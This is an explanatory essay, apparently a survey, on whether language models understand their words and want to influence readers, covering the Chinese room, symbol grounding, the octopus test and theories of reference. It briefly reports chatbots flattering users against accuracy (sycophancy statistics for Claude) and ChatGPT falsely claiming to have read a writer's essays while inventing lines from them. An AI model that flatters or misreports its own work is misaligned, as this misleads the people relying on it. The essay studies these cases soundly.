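# Do language models understand what they say, and do they want to influence people?

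## What the two questions ask

A language model is a computer system that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text will continue. Companies turn these models into chatbots and software agents, which now inform, advise and persuade people on most subjects. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether these systems understand the text they produce, and whether they have intentions or motives about how it affects readers. Such doubts are much older than language models. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, opens with Descartes, who thought it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words into a fitting answer to whatever someone said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". Machines now routinely produce such answers, so the debate has shifted to what this ability shows about them.

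Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a friend repeated a secret, and asks whether to confront her. The reply includes the sentence "I'm worried you'll regret it". This is an ordinary exchange. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a random sample of one million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. In roughly 6 per cent of them, people wanted personal guidance, often asking "Should I…?", and 12 per cent of that group asked about relationships.

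If another friend had sent the same message, the user would assume that the sender knows what regret is, means the confrontation by "it", and really is worried and would rather the user held back. The user can't safely assume any of this about a chatbot. What would it mean for the model to understand the sentence? What would it mean for the model to want the user to hold back?

### Meaning, understanding and caring

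There are four separate questions about the text a language model produces: whether the text has a meaning, whether the model understands it, whether the model means something by it, and whether the model cares what the reader does. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. People tend to answer all four at once by deciding whether the machine "really" talks.

A book's sentences have meaning even though the book understands nothing. Even a person can pass on a sentence without understanding it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe a woman, Sita, who overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and cannot tell whether the speaker means the animal or the sports equipment. She later reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. What she has reported depends on what the earlier speaker meant, which she may not know.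 A theory can likewise hold that a model's words have meaning without claiming that the model understands them. The philosopher Grindrod argues that a model's words are about the world because the model produces them through a mapping between its inner states and states of affairs outside it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this argument is neutral on whether the model does any of this intentionally.

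Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the text has no meaning, because only a speaker's intentions can fix which of several readings counts. "There is something in the boot" could be about a shoe or a car, depending on which variety of English the speaker is using. On their argument, there would be no fact about what "it" refers to in the reply about the friend, unless the word can take its reference from the user's question. They allow for this exception in passing when they discuss the word "tall".

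A speaker can also understand a sentence without meaning it. An interpreter who translates a client's "I'm worried you'll regret it" understands every word but need not be worried about anyone. The word "understand" has more than one sense, so two people who disagree over whether a chatbot understands may only be using the word differently. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential kind that people have, and denies that models have the latter.

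Someone can mean what she says without caring what effect it has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* gives the example of a station employee who announces that the next London train departs at 4 pm. She is doing her job and may not care whether any passenger believes her. Conversely, a dog can want to influence its owner without using language, as when it waits at the door with its lead in its mouth. Something can also affect people without wanting to, as a smoke alarm does when it empties a building. Even if the chatbot's reply did stop the user from confronting her friend, that would not prove that the model wanted this outcome.

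The reply is also partly about the speaker, since anyone who asserts "I'm worried" is claiming to be worried. If the sentence has its ordinary English meaning and the model has no state that counts as worry, then either the sentence is false or nobody has asserted it.

### How developers make a language model

Many arguments on both sides start from how developers build these systems. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, with a numerical weight on each connection between them. Input passes through the layers as lists of numbers, and the weights determine the output. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a person doing so by hand, by repeatedly adjusting them slightly to reduce the network's error on examples.

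The examples are stretches of text cut into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. A model's vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, *From Tokens To Agents*, 2026), though the larger K2-Horizon models use 250,624 (K2 Team, *K2-Horizon*, 2026). The network turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises that list at each layer using information from earlier tokens. The numbers for "it" in the chatbot's reply can therefore carry information from the word "confront" in the user's question.

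At the end the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Usually, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on that token.

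Developers call the first and largest round of training "pretraining". The largest K2-Horizon model processed 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and other material. About 10 trillion tokens of the family's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that software generated them. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists synthetic text, in a corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens. Language models therefore no longer learn only from what people have written, which matters to anyone who thinks a model's words inherit their meaning from human writers.

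Pretraining produces a network that continues text plausibly but does not reliably reply to the user. Given the user's story about her friend, it might continue the story or write comments from a web forum. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it further on example questions and answers. Then people or other models rate its responses, and the developers adjust the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. They often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the ratings and stand in for the raters.

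Developers also train models with signals other than ratings. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a preference for rewards that a program can check, with a reward model used where there is no clear right answer. The developers of the biggest K2-Horizon model had versions of it act in settings such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. A verifier scored the outcome, and training favoured the actions that succeeded. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, the general name for training by reward, to teach its reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

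Post-training can affect exchanges like the one about the friend. Anthropic found sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, in 9 per cent of Claude's guidance conversations and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. For post-training, the company then invented relationship scenarios, had the model produce two responses to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against the company's written account of how Claude should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship guidance. Other things had also changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not claim to know how much the new data contributed. Even if the data caused the whole drop, the change could be in what the model wants or only in what it tends to write.

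When a chatbot is running, software picks one token from the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It usually picks by sampling, a random choice in which likelier tokens come up more often. After "I'm worried you'll", the candidates might include "regret", "lose" and "hurt", so a second run on the same question may end in different advice. This variation is a problem for the view that the words express a settled wish. For Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the crucial question about goals is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them. They also suggest that questions about inner representation primarily concern the network, while questions about dispositions to act concern the chatbot.

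An agent is a model inside a larger program that lets it use tools such as web search, act over many steps and keep a memory. Some agents store their memory as plain text. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents whose memory files contain sentences about what the agents have observed and want. Such an agent could carry the line "I want her to wait a week" from one conversation to the next and act on it, but we would need a theory of desire to tell whether the line records a desire.

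Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts the next token and so cannot understand or want anything. The inference is mistaken because it overlooks post-training, which optimises the network for other things, and because it treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does. Showing that a model does understand something would still require evidence about the trained network.

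### Aboutness, saying and wanting

Philosophers call aboutness intentionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, or to represent or stand for them. Beliefs and fears have intentionality just as intentions do, so the word does not mean doing something on purpose. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental states have it and that nothing else does. It puzzled him that the object of a mental state need not exist. For example, people admire Sherlock Holmes, and they worry about someone feeling a regret that may never come.

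Words seem to be an exception to Brentano's claim, since a book is about things but has no mind. The usual reply, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* explains, is that the book's sentences have only derived intentionality, which comes from the writer and readers who interpret them, while those people's thoughts have original intentionality. A chatbot's sentences could be about the user's friend in only the derived way. It is much harder to establish whether any state inside the model has original intentionality about her.

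Sentence meaning is what a sentence means in the language, and speaker meaning is what someone means by using it on an occasion. When Alice asks Bill if he wants to go to the cinema, he answers "I have to work". The sentence is about work, but Bill also means that he is not coming. Similarly, "I'm worried you'll regret it" reports a worry, but a friend who sent it would probably mean "don't".

Belief, desire and intention are attitudes, or mental states directed at some state of affairs. To believe something is, roughly, to take it to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* separates belief from desire by direction of fit: a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world becomes as the person wants it. Intention adds commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) applies the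 word to plans for the future, the further aim with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. It treats an intention as more than the strongest desire of the moment. Here, a motive is a desire or goal of the system's own that helps explain why it acts as it does.

In the case of the friend, the model would believe that a confrontation will go badly, want the user to hold back, and intend to bring that about by writing the sentence. Attributing such attitudes lets people predict one another. Anyone who knows that Jay wants to avoid Sally, and that he has heard she will be at the party, expects him to stay home. Similarly, a model that wanted the user to hold back should return to the subject if she changed it, and try another argument if the first one failed. There would be no reason to expect either from a model that only writes what such replies usually contain.

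An influential account of meaning connects the questions about understanding and motive. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) argues that to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to affect an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention.

Answers to the two questions fall into four positions. Sceptics hold that a system trained on text alone has no connection to the things words stand for, and so understands nothing. Others reply that the words keep the meaning they have among the people who use the language, regardless of what the model intends, if anything. Some make the bolder claim that models have beliefs and desires, because attributing these states to them best explains what they do. Some philosophers tie meaning to social norms, so that saying something requires a speaker who can be held responsible for using the words correctly.

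## The case that language models understand nothing

Sceptics agree that language models understand nothing, but they disagree about what the models lack. Some think no program could ever be enough for understanding. Others think the models lack a link between words and things, which a camera or a robot body might supply, or an intention to say one thing rather than another. Better models weaken only some of these arguments.

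### The Chinese room

In the 1970s some researchers held that a computer running the right program would literally understand what it processed. The philosopher Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called this view "strong AI" and tried to refute it with a thought experiment. His example of such a program came from Roger Schank's group at Yale and answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one and storms out without paying. The program could correctly answer that he did not eat it, though that detail is not in the story.

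Searle imagines that someone locks him in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. The people outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to the earlier ones purely by shape, and then a third, with rules about which characters to hand back in response to which. He doesn't know that they call the three batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call the rules a program and the characters he hands back answers. Eventually he gets so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands only the English.

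Searle does everything a computer does when it runs the program, and he doesn't understand Chinese. So running the program isn't enough for understanding. He thinks this holds for every program, because he could follow any other set of rules with just as little understanding. In the case of the friend who repeated a secret, he might hand out the Chinese for "I'm worried you'll regret it" without knowing that there was a friend. He would have wishes of his own, such as getting out of the room, but none about what the user did next.

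The argument changes little if the rulebook is replaced with a language model's learned weights, because a person with enough time and paper could do the model's arithmetic by hand. Searle considered a program that simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man running the simulation by opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that his criticism covers neural networks as well as programs built from explicit rules.

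Searle presented the story to AI researchers and collected their objections. Some at Berkeley gave what he calls the systems reply, which says that he is only one part of the room and that the understanding belongs to the whole, including the rulebook and the scratch paper. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do every calculation in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If someone insists that a subsystem in him understands Chinese, he asks what evidence there is for it apart from the good answers. By that standard, he says, his stomach might understand things too, since it also processes information at some level of description.

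The memorising answer is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a person must understand whatever any part of him understands, which isn't obvious. For example, a man's immune system can distinguish between two viruses when he can't. But Searle is right that his opponents need some reason, beyond the quality of its answers, to think the system understands.

In the robot reply, researchers at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle notes that by adding causal contact with the world, they already concede that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes. He would presumably make the same argument about a model that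 takes in photographs.

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he holds that brains are machines that produce understanding through their biological causal powers. He also allows that some other material might have the same powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies his broader target as functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever it is made of. A functionalist can accept that the man in the room understands no Chinese but deny that this settles whether the whole system does. Searle never specifies which powers of the brain produce understanding, so his argument offers no way to check whether a new machine has them.

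The man in the Chinese room is conscious, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) makes a similar point about someone who copies hieroglyphs. The copyist is conscious and has a goal, but this doesn't guarantee that the copying expresses anything true or false. If this is right, even proving that a language model was conscious would not show that it meant anything by its words.

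### The dictionary with no way out

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how a system's symbols could have meaning that doesn't come from the people who interpret them. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every string of characters she looks up leads only to more characters. An adult might just manage it, as codebreakers have with ancient languages, because she already has a language and knows what people tend to write about. Someone with no first language could not start. Harnad adds in a note that the task would be just as impossible for such a learner with access to all of Chinese literature.

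Harnad thought that a machine could escape the circle of words defined only by other words. If it learned from images and corrections to pick out horses and stripes, it could then learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" and recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. Most words could get their meaning indirectly like this. According to *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), the regress of definitions stops once enough words are linked to the world, though how many that takes is an open question. So the objection to a chatbot trained only on text is that it has no linked words to start from, rather than that it has never seen a zebra.

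Harnad was criticizing programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He thought neural networks could be part of the solution, because they could learn to connect names with sensory input. Language models are neural networks, but they are usually pretrained on text instead of the images or sounds Harnad had in mind. Millière and Buckner therefore say that language models face a version of the same problem, because they can learn which tokens tend to follow which, apparently without connecting any of them to the things they stand for.

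The analogy has a gap, however. A dictionary defines words, while a large body of text also records how people used them to talk about horses, trains and their friends. Harnad says that this extra material would not help, but he gives no argument for that claim. Whether a network can recover something about the world from such records is partly a question about its inner states.

### The octopus

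The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply Harnad's worry to language models. By "form" they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Meaning, for them, is a relation between forms and communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains each pair (e, i) in which someone can use expression e to evoke intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. They also hold that expressions have standing meanings in a language such as English, and that the relation between the two also connects words to something outside language.

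1. Meaning connects expressions to communicative intents, which are about things outside language.
2. The training data of a pure language model contain only expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to work out what they connect to.
4. So a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning.

In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to send after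 similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she assumes that a person with something to say wrote the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and needs advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here, because it does not know what sticks or bears are.

This story contains a claim of principle, that form alone cannot yield meaning, and a prediction, that a learner with only form would eventually be found out. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate that followed, separates the two. It quotes Bender as saying that the point was what is missing from the octopus's input, never whether the octopus could fool A. Koller, however, endorsed the prediction, saying that unrestricted communication would in the end expose a form-only learner. Searle's argument differs here, because he lets the man in the room answer perfectly.

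The prediction has done badly on practical problems. Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and one of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Its completions of "Three plus five equals" included seven, six and ten. They argued that such sums were beyond any pure language model. Within months, the blogger Gwern Branwen tried their prompts on GPT-3, a larger text predictor, which got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear. Chatbots now handle the bear problem without difficulty, and by 2026 Millière and Buckner could report that leading models match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming.

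Bender and Koller have two defences. The first is that they only predicted that a text-only learner would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", without specifying the test. No list of successes can rule out a further test that the learner would fail, but this is because the prediction is so weak. Their better defence is that the chatbots of 2026 are not text-only learners in their sense. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they allow that a system might learn some meaning from data that pair text with photographs, or from code accompanied by tests of what it should output. Post-training on ratings and checked results plausibly adds information of this kind. The success of current chatbots therefore does not refute their claim about what text-only learners can learn in principle, though that claim, even if true, does not show that current chatbots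 understand nothing.

The claim about what is possible in principle depends mainly on the third premise. If text carries traces of the world its writers described, a learner might reconstruct some of what the words connect to. Bender and Koller reply that more text doesn't help, because people keep forming new intents and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Their reply assumes that memorising is the only alternative to understanding. A learner could also find general rules that work for new messages. We would then still have to ask whether having those rules amounts to knowing what the words mean.

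### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means involving chance, and the phrase describes a model as something that strings together pieces of language it has observed, according to how likely they are to combine, with no reference to meaning. Most of the paper is about the expense and environmental impact of ever larger models, and the need to choose and document training data carefully. At the time, the best-known models mostly just continued text, and post-trained chatbots were not yet familiar to the public.

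Many people now use the phrase to mean that models repeat what they have read, which is false as a general description. Millière and Buckner acknowledge that models memorise some passages word for word, but cite evidence that this capacity is limited and that models produce text found nowhere in their training data. They contrast language models with "Blockhead", a machine Ned Block imagined in a 1981 paper, which converses by looking up each reply in a giant table of all possible exchanges.

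The phrase's remaining claim is that the text has no communicative intent behind it and that readers supply the meaning. Underwood (2021), in *latent spaces of culture*, replies that historians find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins, none of which had a single author with a clear purpose. If only intentional communication had meaning, he says, we would find little meaning in the past. This is a good reason to take a model's text seriously as an object of study, but it doesn't show that the model understands the text, because an object such as a ruin can have meaning without understanding anything.

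### No intention, no meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs are meaningless, a more radical claim than that the models lack understanding. They hold that words have literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and beliefs, which language models cannot plausibly have. On their view, the sentence "I'm worried you'll regret it" has no literal meaning when a chatbot produces it.

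Hattiangadi and Schoubye return to Sita and the bat to show that intentions matter. This time Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in the window, mistakes it for the animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what it is and naturally takes her to mean the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though every listener understood it differently.

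Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this from ambiguous words to all words. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and the same string could belong to endlessly many possible languages. The conventions of English give "regret" its meaning, but a speaker has to latch on to those conventions rather than others. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say the attitudes this requires can be implicit, in reply to the objection that small children talk perfectly well without any beliefs about conventions. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and intending the animal just means that the animal concept leads her to speak.

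They then give several reasons to think that models lack even implicit attitudes of this kind. Tokens often don't correspond to words or other units of meaning. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it marks its numbers as language. The word "bat" enters the network as the same list of numbers, whichever kind of bat is meant. And since developers train the network from start to finish to predict tokens, any beliefs it had would be about tokens, and its only intention would be to predict them.

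This part of the argument is weaker. The numbers for "bat" are the same only when they enter the network. Each layer then revises them using the surrounding words, so the network's inner states can end up different for the two kinds of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can fairly reply that a list of numbers is open to many interpretations, but so is a pattern of activity in Sita's brain. They explain her concepts by a systematic correspondence between inner units and what those units stand for, and they can't rule out by reflection alone that a network has such units. They also treat training on human feedback as more practice at predicting tokens, although this training can reward a whole response because people prefer it.

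The claim that meaning requires intention is therefore the stronger half of the argument, but philosophers who think a word's causal history can determine what it refers to reject that claim too.

People learn a lot from the outputs of language models, which is odd if those outputs are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by imagining an ant whose trail in the sand happens to form the sentence about the bat. Sita would read it automatically, and one of her two concepts would come to mind. She would in effect be pretending that a competent English speaker had written it, though if pressed she would agree that the ant had said nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this kind of meaning "ersatz".

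People can still gain knowledge from ersatz meaning. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat can. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, nothing determines which kind of bat the word stands for. The person asking takes it to mean the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false, so she forms a true belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye acknowledge that this raises a puzzle about why she may rely on the answer. She could trust a friend's word, but on their account a chatbot hasn't given its word about anything.

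### "It only predicts the next word"

Saying that a chatbot only predicts the next word does not show that it understands nothing, though people often argue this way. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. It would be a mistake even about a model that had only been through pretraining, because what training rewards does not determine how the resulting system earns the reward. Natural selection, for example, favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it produced animals that can see and remember.

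Grammar is a simple example. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model must prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. A model could get many such sentences right through shallow shortcuts, so researchers control what it is trained on. Millière and Buckner report that models trained only on text in which the subject and verb are next to each other still make the verb agree with its subject when many words separate them. The models were trained only to predict text, but they learned something closer to a rule of grammar than to a list of common word pairs.

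This reply is limited because a model can succeed for the wrong reasons, such as having seen the test questions in training. Millière and Buckner note that small changes in wording sometimes make performance collapse. The reply also doesn't answer Searle's argument, which applies to any program, or Bender and Koller's, which concerns what the training data contain.

A more careful version of the argument, for which Millière and Buckner cite Titus (2024), is that sensitivity to statistical properties explains a model's behaviour better than sensitivity to meaning does. In the reply about the friend, "regret" might have followed "I'm worried you'll" because it fits what the user is likely to feel, or because it tends to occur in texts of this kind. If the statistical explanation accounts for everything, we don't need to appeal to meaning.

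In a thought experiment that supports this view, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language, English*, has the syntax of English but wildly different meanings. Its texts have exactly the same statistics as English texts. A model trained on them would plausibly have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so it would seem to be sensitive to the statistics and not to the meanings.

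But it is hard to change what words mean without changing the texts. If "bat" had meant a kind of tree, people would have written about its leaves. The statistics of a language depend on what its words mean and on what the world is like, so a system that closely tracks those statistics may be tracking meaning indirectly. The two explanations would then be compatible. Which is better for a given model depends partly on how it works internally.

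### What better performance could settle

A chatbot's performance can neither refute nor support Searle's argument, because he grants perfect answers from the start. Performance is also irrelevant to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that meaning requires intention. On their view, a chatbot's flawless answer about flying mammals is as meaningless as a garbled one. Bender and Koller's claim about what is possible in principle doesn't depend on performance either, though it applies only to systems that learn from form alone. Their prediction about practical problems has turned out to be wrong. Titus's view could be revised in either direction as models do new things, because it concerns the best explanation of what they do.

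Harnad says that if symbols alone produced all the intelligent behaviour engineers wanted, there would be no reason to demand that the symbols have any meaning of their own. Conversation therefore cannot settle whether a machine understands what it says. He proposes a "Total Turing Test", in which a machine must also recognise, sort and handle the things it talks about as well as a person does. He thinks a machine that passed would be grounded in the world, but he admits that even this would not guarantee that it had captured subjective meaning.

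Searle would not accept that test either. He concedes that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to think it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks we would change our minds once we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour.

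## The case that the words have meaning whatever the model intends

A middle position between scepticism and crediting models with minds holds that a chatbot's English sentences mean what they ordinarily mean in English, even if the chatbot understands and intends nothing. One reason to accept it is that people seem to rely on it when they criticise chatbots. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss an exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to show a literary agent. When she asked if it was actually reading them, it replied that it was, "every word", and mentioned lines she had never written. It had not retrieved her essays. Most people would say that its answer was false, and it can only be false if it has a meaning.

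A sceptic could say instead that the text merely caused Guinzburg to form false beliefs. Stone and Stojnić think this way of talking would make a lot of human language meaningless too. In one of their examples, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for the doctor's child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." The nurse tests a patient at four and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. The doctor didn't intend to tell the nurse anything, but it would be bizarre to call the message meaningless. However, the doctor did intend to write English to someone, so the example doesn't show that a message could have meaning with no intention behind it. To show that, the middle position needs another account of where meaning comes from.

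### How a name stays attached to its bearer

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s against the natural view that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt one of Kripke's arguments to language models. In their example, Luke, who is taking a logic class, first learns of the mathematician Peano from a single sentence: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He texts this news to a friend, but Kurt Gödel actually proved it. Luke's text is clearly a false statement about Peano. If beliefs fixed reference, it would be a true statement about Gödel, because Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel.

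Kripke proposes instead that a name refers to whatever its history leads back to. A baby is born in Italy in 1858, and people start calling him Peano. His colleagues pick up the name from people who know him. Mathematicians who never meet him read it in journals and put it in textbooks, and someone copies it from a textbook onto a web page. Luke reads the page, and his word "Peano" refers to the man at the start of the chain, whatever Luke believes about him. A developer might also put the page into a model's training text. Training adjusts the model's weights to predict the name in its context, and the model later writes "Peano" in reply to a question about arithmetic. If the reply repeats Luke's error, then on this theory the model has produced a false sentence about Peano.

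Putnam extended the idea to words for kinds of things. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. Even before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, "water" referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids people had been using the word for. Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech but can still use "beech" to refer to beeches, because they defer to people who know the difference.

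This gives Mandelkern and Linzen a reply to Bender and Koller's premise that the training data contain only expressions. Those expressions have histories, which can fix what a word refers to even if the learner knows nothing about them. A similar reply applies to the argument about English*, the imaginary language with the statistics of English but different meanings. Suppose developers on Earth and Twin Earth trained identical networks on texts that matched letter for letter. The two models would write exactly the same sentences containing "water", but on Putnam's view the word would refer to a different liquid on each planet, so models that are identical inside can produce words with different meanings. But this difference would not affect anything either model did, so it can't be evidence that they understand the word.

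### Whether repeating a name takes an intention

Kripke added that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. Without this condition, a woman who heard about Napoleon and gave his name to her pet aardvark would still be referring to the emperor when she used the name for her pet. If a model can't form this intention, the chain that connects the name "Peano" to the man doesn't extend to the model's use of it.

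Mandelkern and Linzen leave this problem open. In their view, whether a model can refer to Peano depends on whether it belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to him. They argue that membership can't require explicit thoughts about reference, since small children use names without having such thoughts. At most it requires an implicit intention to use words as the community does, which models may or may not have. They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, which he controls with his brainwaves. In time he writes fairly normal messages, and they expect most people to agree that he can refer to Peano. Izzy is a good example of reference without sensory contact, but he is less helpful on intention, because he is human and one of his messages is "Get me out of here!" We may accept that he refers because we assume that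 he has ordinary human intentions.

Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* assumes that models have no mental states like ours but argues that they can still refer to things. Kripke's condition is meant to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. As Millière and Buckner explain Koch's view, a model's design does this instead, because developers build it to reproduce the patterns in its training data. They report that Pepp drops the condition altogether. She points to cases in which people refer to something involuntarily, and to children's competence with names, and concludes that mechanical repetition can be enough for reference. Borg holds that a model's words have their standard meanings because the model defers to the linguistic community, much as most of us do with "beech", but she denies that this gives the model any original intentionality.

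If Pepp is right, something other than a missing intention must explain why the aardvark's name doesn't refer to the emperor. Stone and Stojnić say that the aardvark's owner has coined a new word with the same spelling. As evidence, they note that nobody can say "Napoleon lost at Waterloo and needs a bath" and mean the emperor in the first half and the aardvark in the second. They argue that the situation in which she introduces the word makes it new, rather than her intention.

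The disagreement has practical consequences because models now learn partly from text that other models wrote. If passing on a name always requires an intention, a name that one model learns from another may no longer refer to anything, but if design or repetition is enough, it still refers to what it did before.

### Choosing between words that look the same

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argued that only a speaker's intention can determine whether "bat" stands for the animal or the sports equipment. Stone and Stojnić offer slips of the tongue as a counterexample. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might say "rats" instead. She has then said something false about rats, and would lose the point, though she never intended to use that word. Psychologists attribute such slips to competition between words. A concept activates several related words at once, and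 the speaker says the most active one. Stone and Stojnić think this selection process, rather than any intention, determines which word someone has used.

They argue that something similar happens in a language model. During training, the network's states for "racket" move in one direction when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and in another when words like "din" and "banging" are. They cite evidence that trained models separate fine-grained word senses this way. Each of these states has a history that leads back to people talking about either sports equipment or noise.

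This view is closer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's than it seems. On their account, Sita, who mistakes a piece of sports equipment for an animal, intends the animal simply because her concept of the animal leads her to speak. Stone and Stojnić could agree that her sentence is false, because the word for the animal won the competition. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a network's states can play the same role as Sita's concepts, which depends on how those states work.

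Pronouns are harder, because the history of "it" doesn't determine what "it" refers to in a particular conversation. Stone and Stojnić hold that, by the rules of language, a pronoun refers to the most prominent candidate. They discuss a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers think the speaker has mistakenly called Reagan "her". If they were just working out what the speaker intended, they would settle on Thatcher. If Stone and Stojnić are right, "it" in "I'm worried you'll regret it" refers to confronting the friend, because the user's question made that prominent. This part of their argument is more controversial than the part about names, because many philosophers still think a speaker's intentions settle such cases.

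### Libraries, photocopiers and new sentences

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defends bibliotechnism, the view that models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses, and that their text has meaning only because it derives from text that people wrote. If a page about Shakespeare blew into a faulty photocopier, the copies would still be about Shakespeare. But models also write sentences that nobody has written before. The paper addresses the worry that such a sentence might have no meaning, even if each of its words has inherited one.

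Lederman and Mahowald compare two simple programs. One picks words at random from a collection of texts. If it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words have meaning but the sentence doesn't, because their order is an accident. The other program replaces the name in that sentence, giving "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Preserving grammar isn't always enough, since a sentence can be grammatical nonsense. They suggest that intelligibility is what matters. Models trained on intelligible text almost always write intelligible text, and they would presumably write gibberish if trained on gibberish. This dependence on the training text lets a new sentence have meaning as a whole.

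Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a model without mental states might still use words meaningfully in its own right. This contradicts the view that, by definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce text whose meaning is not borrowed. He thinks the debate has relied too much on theories of how thoughts get their content. Words differ from thoughts because anyone who uses them relies on a language that already exists, so he turns to two theories of how words get their meaning.

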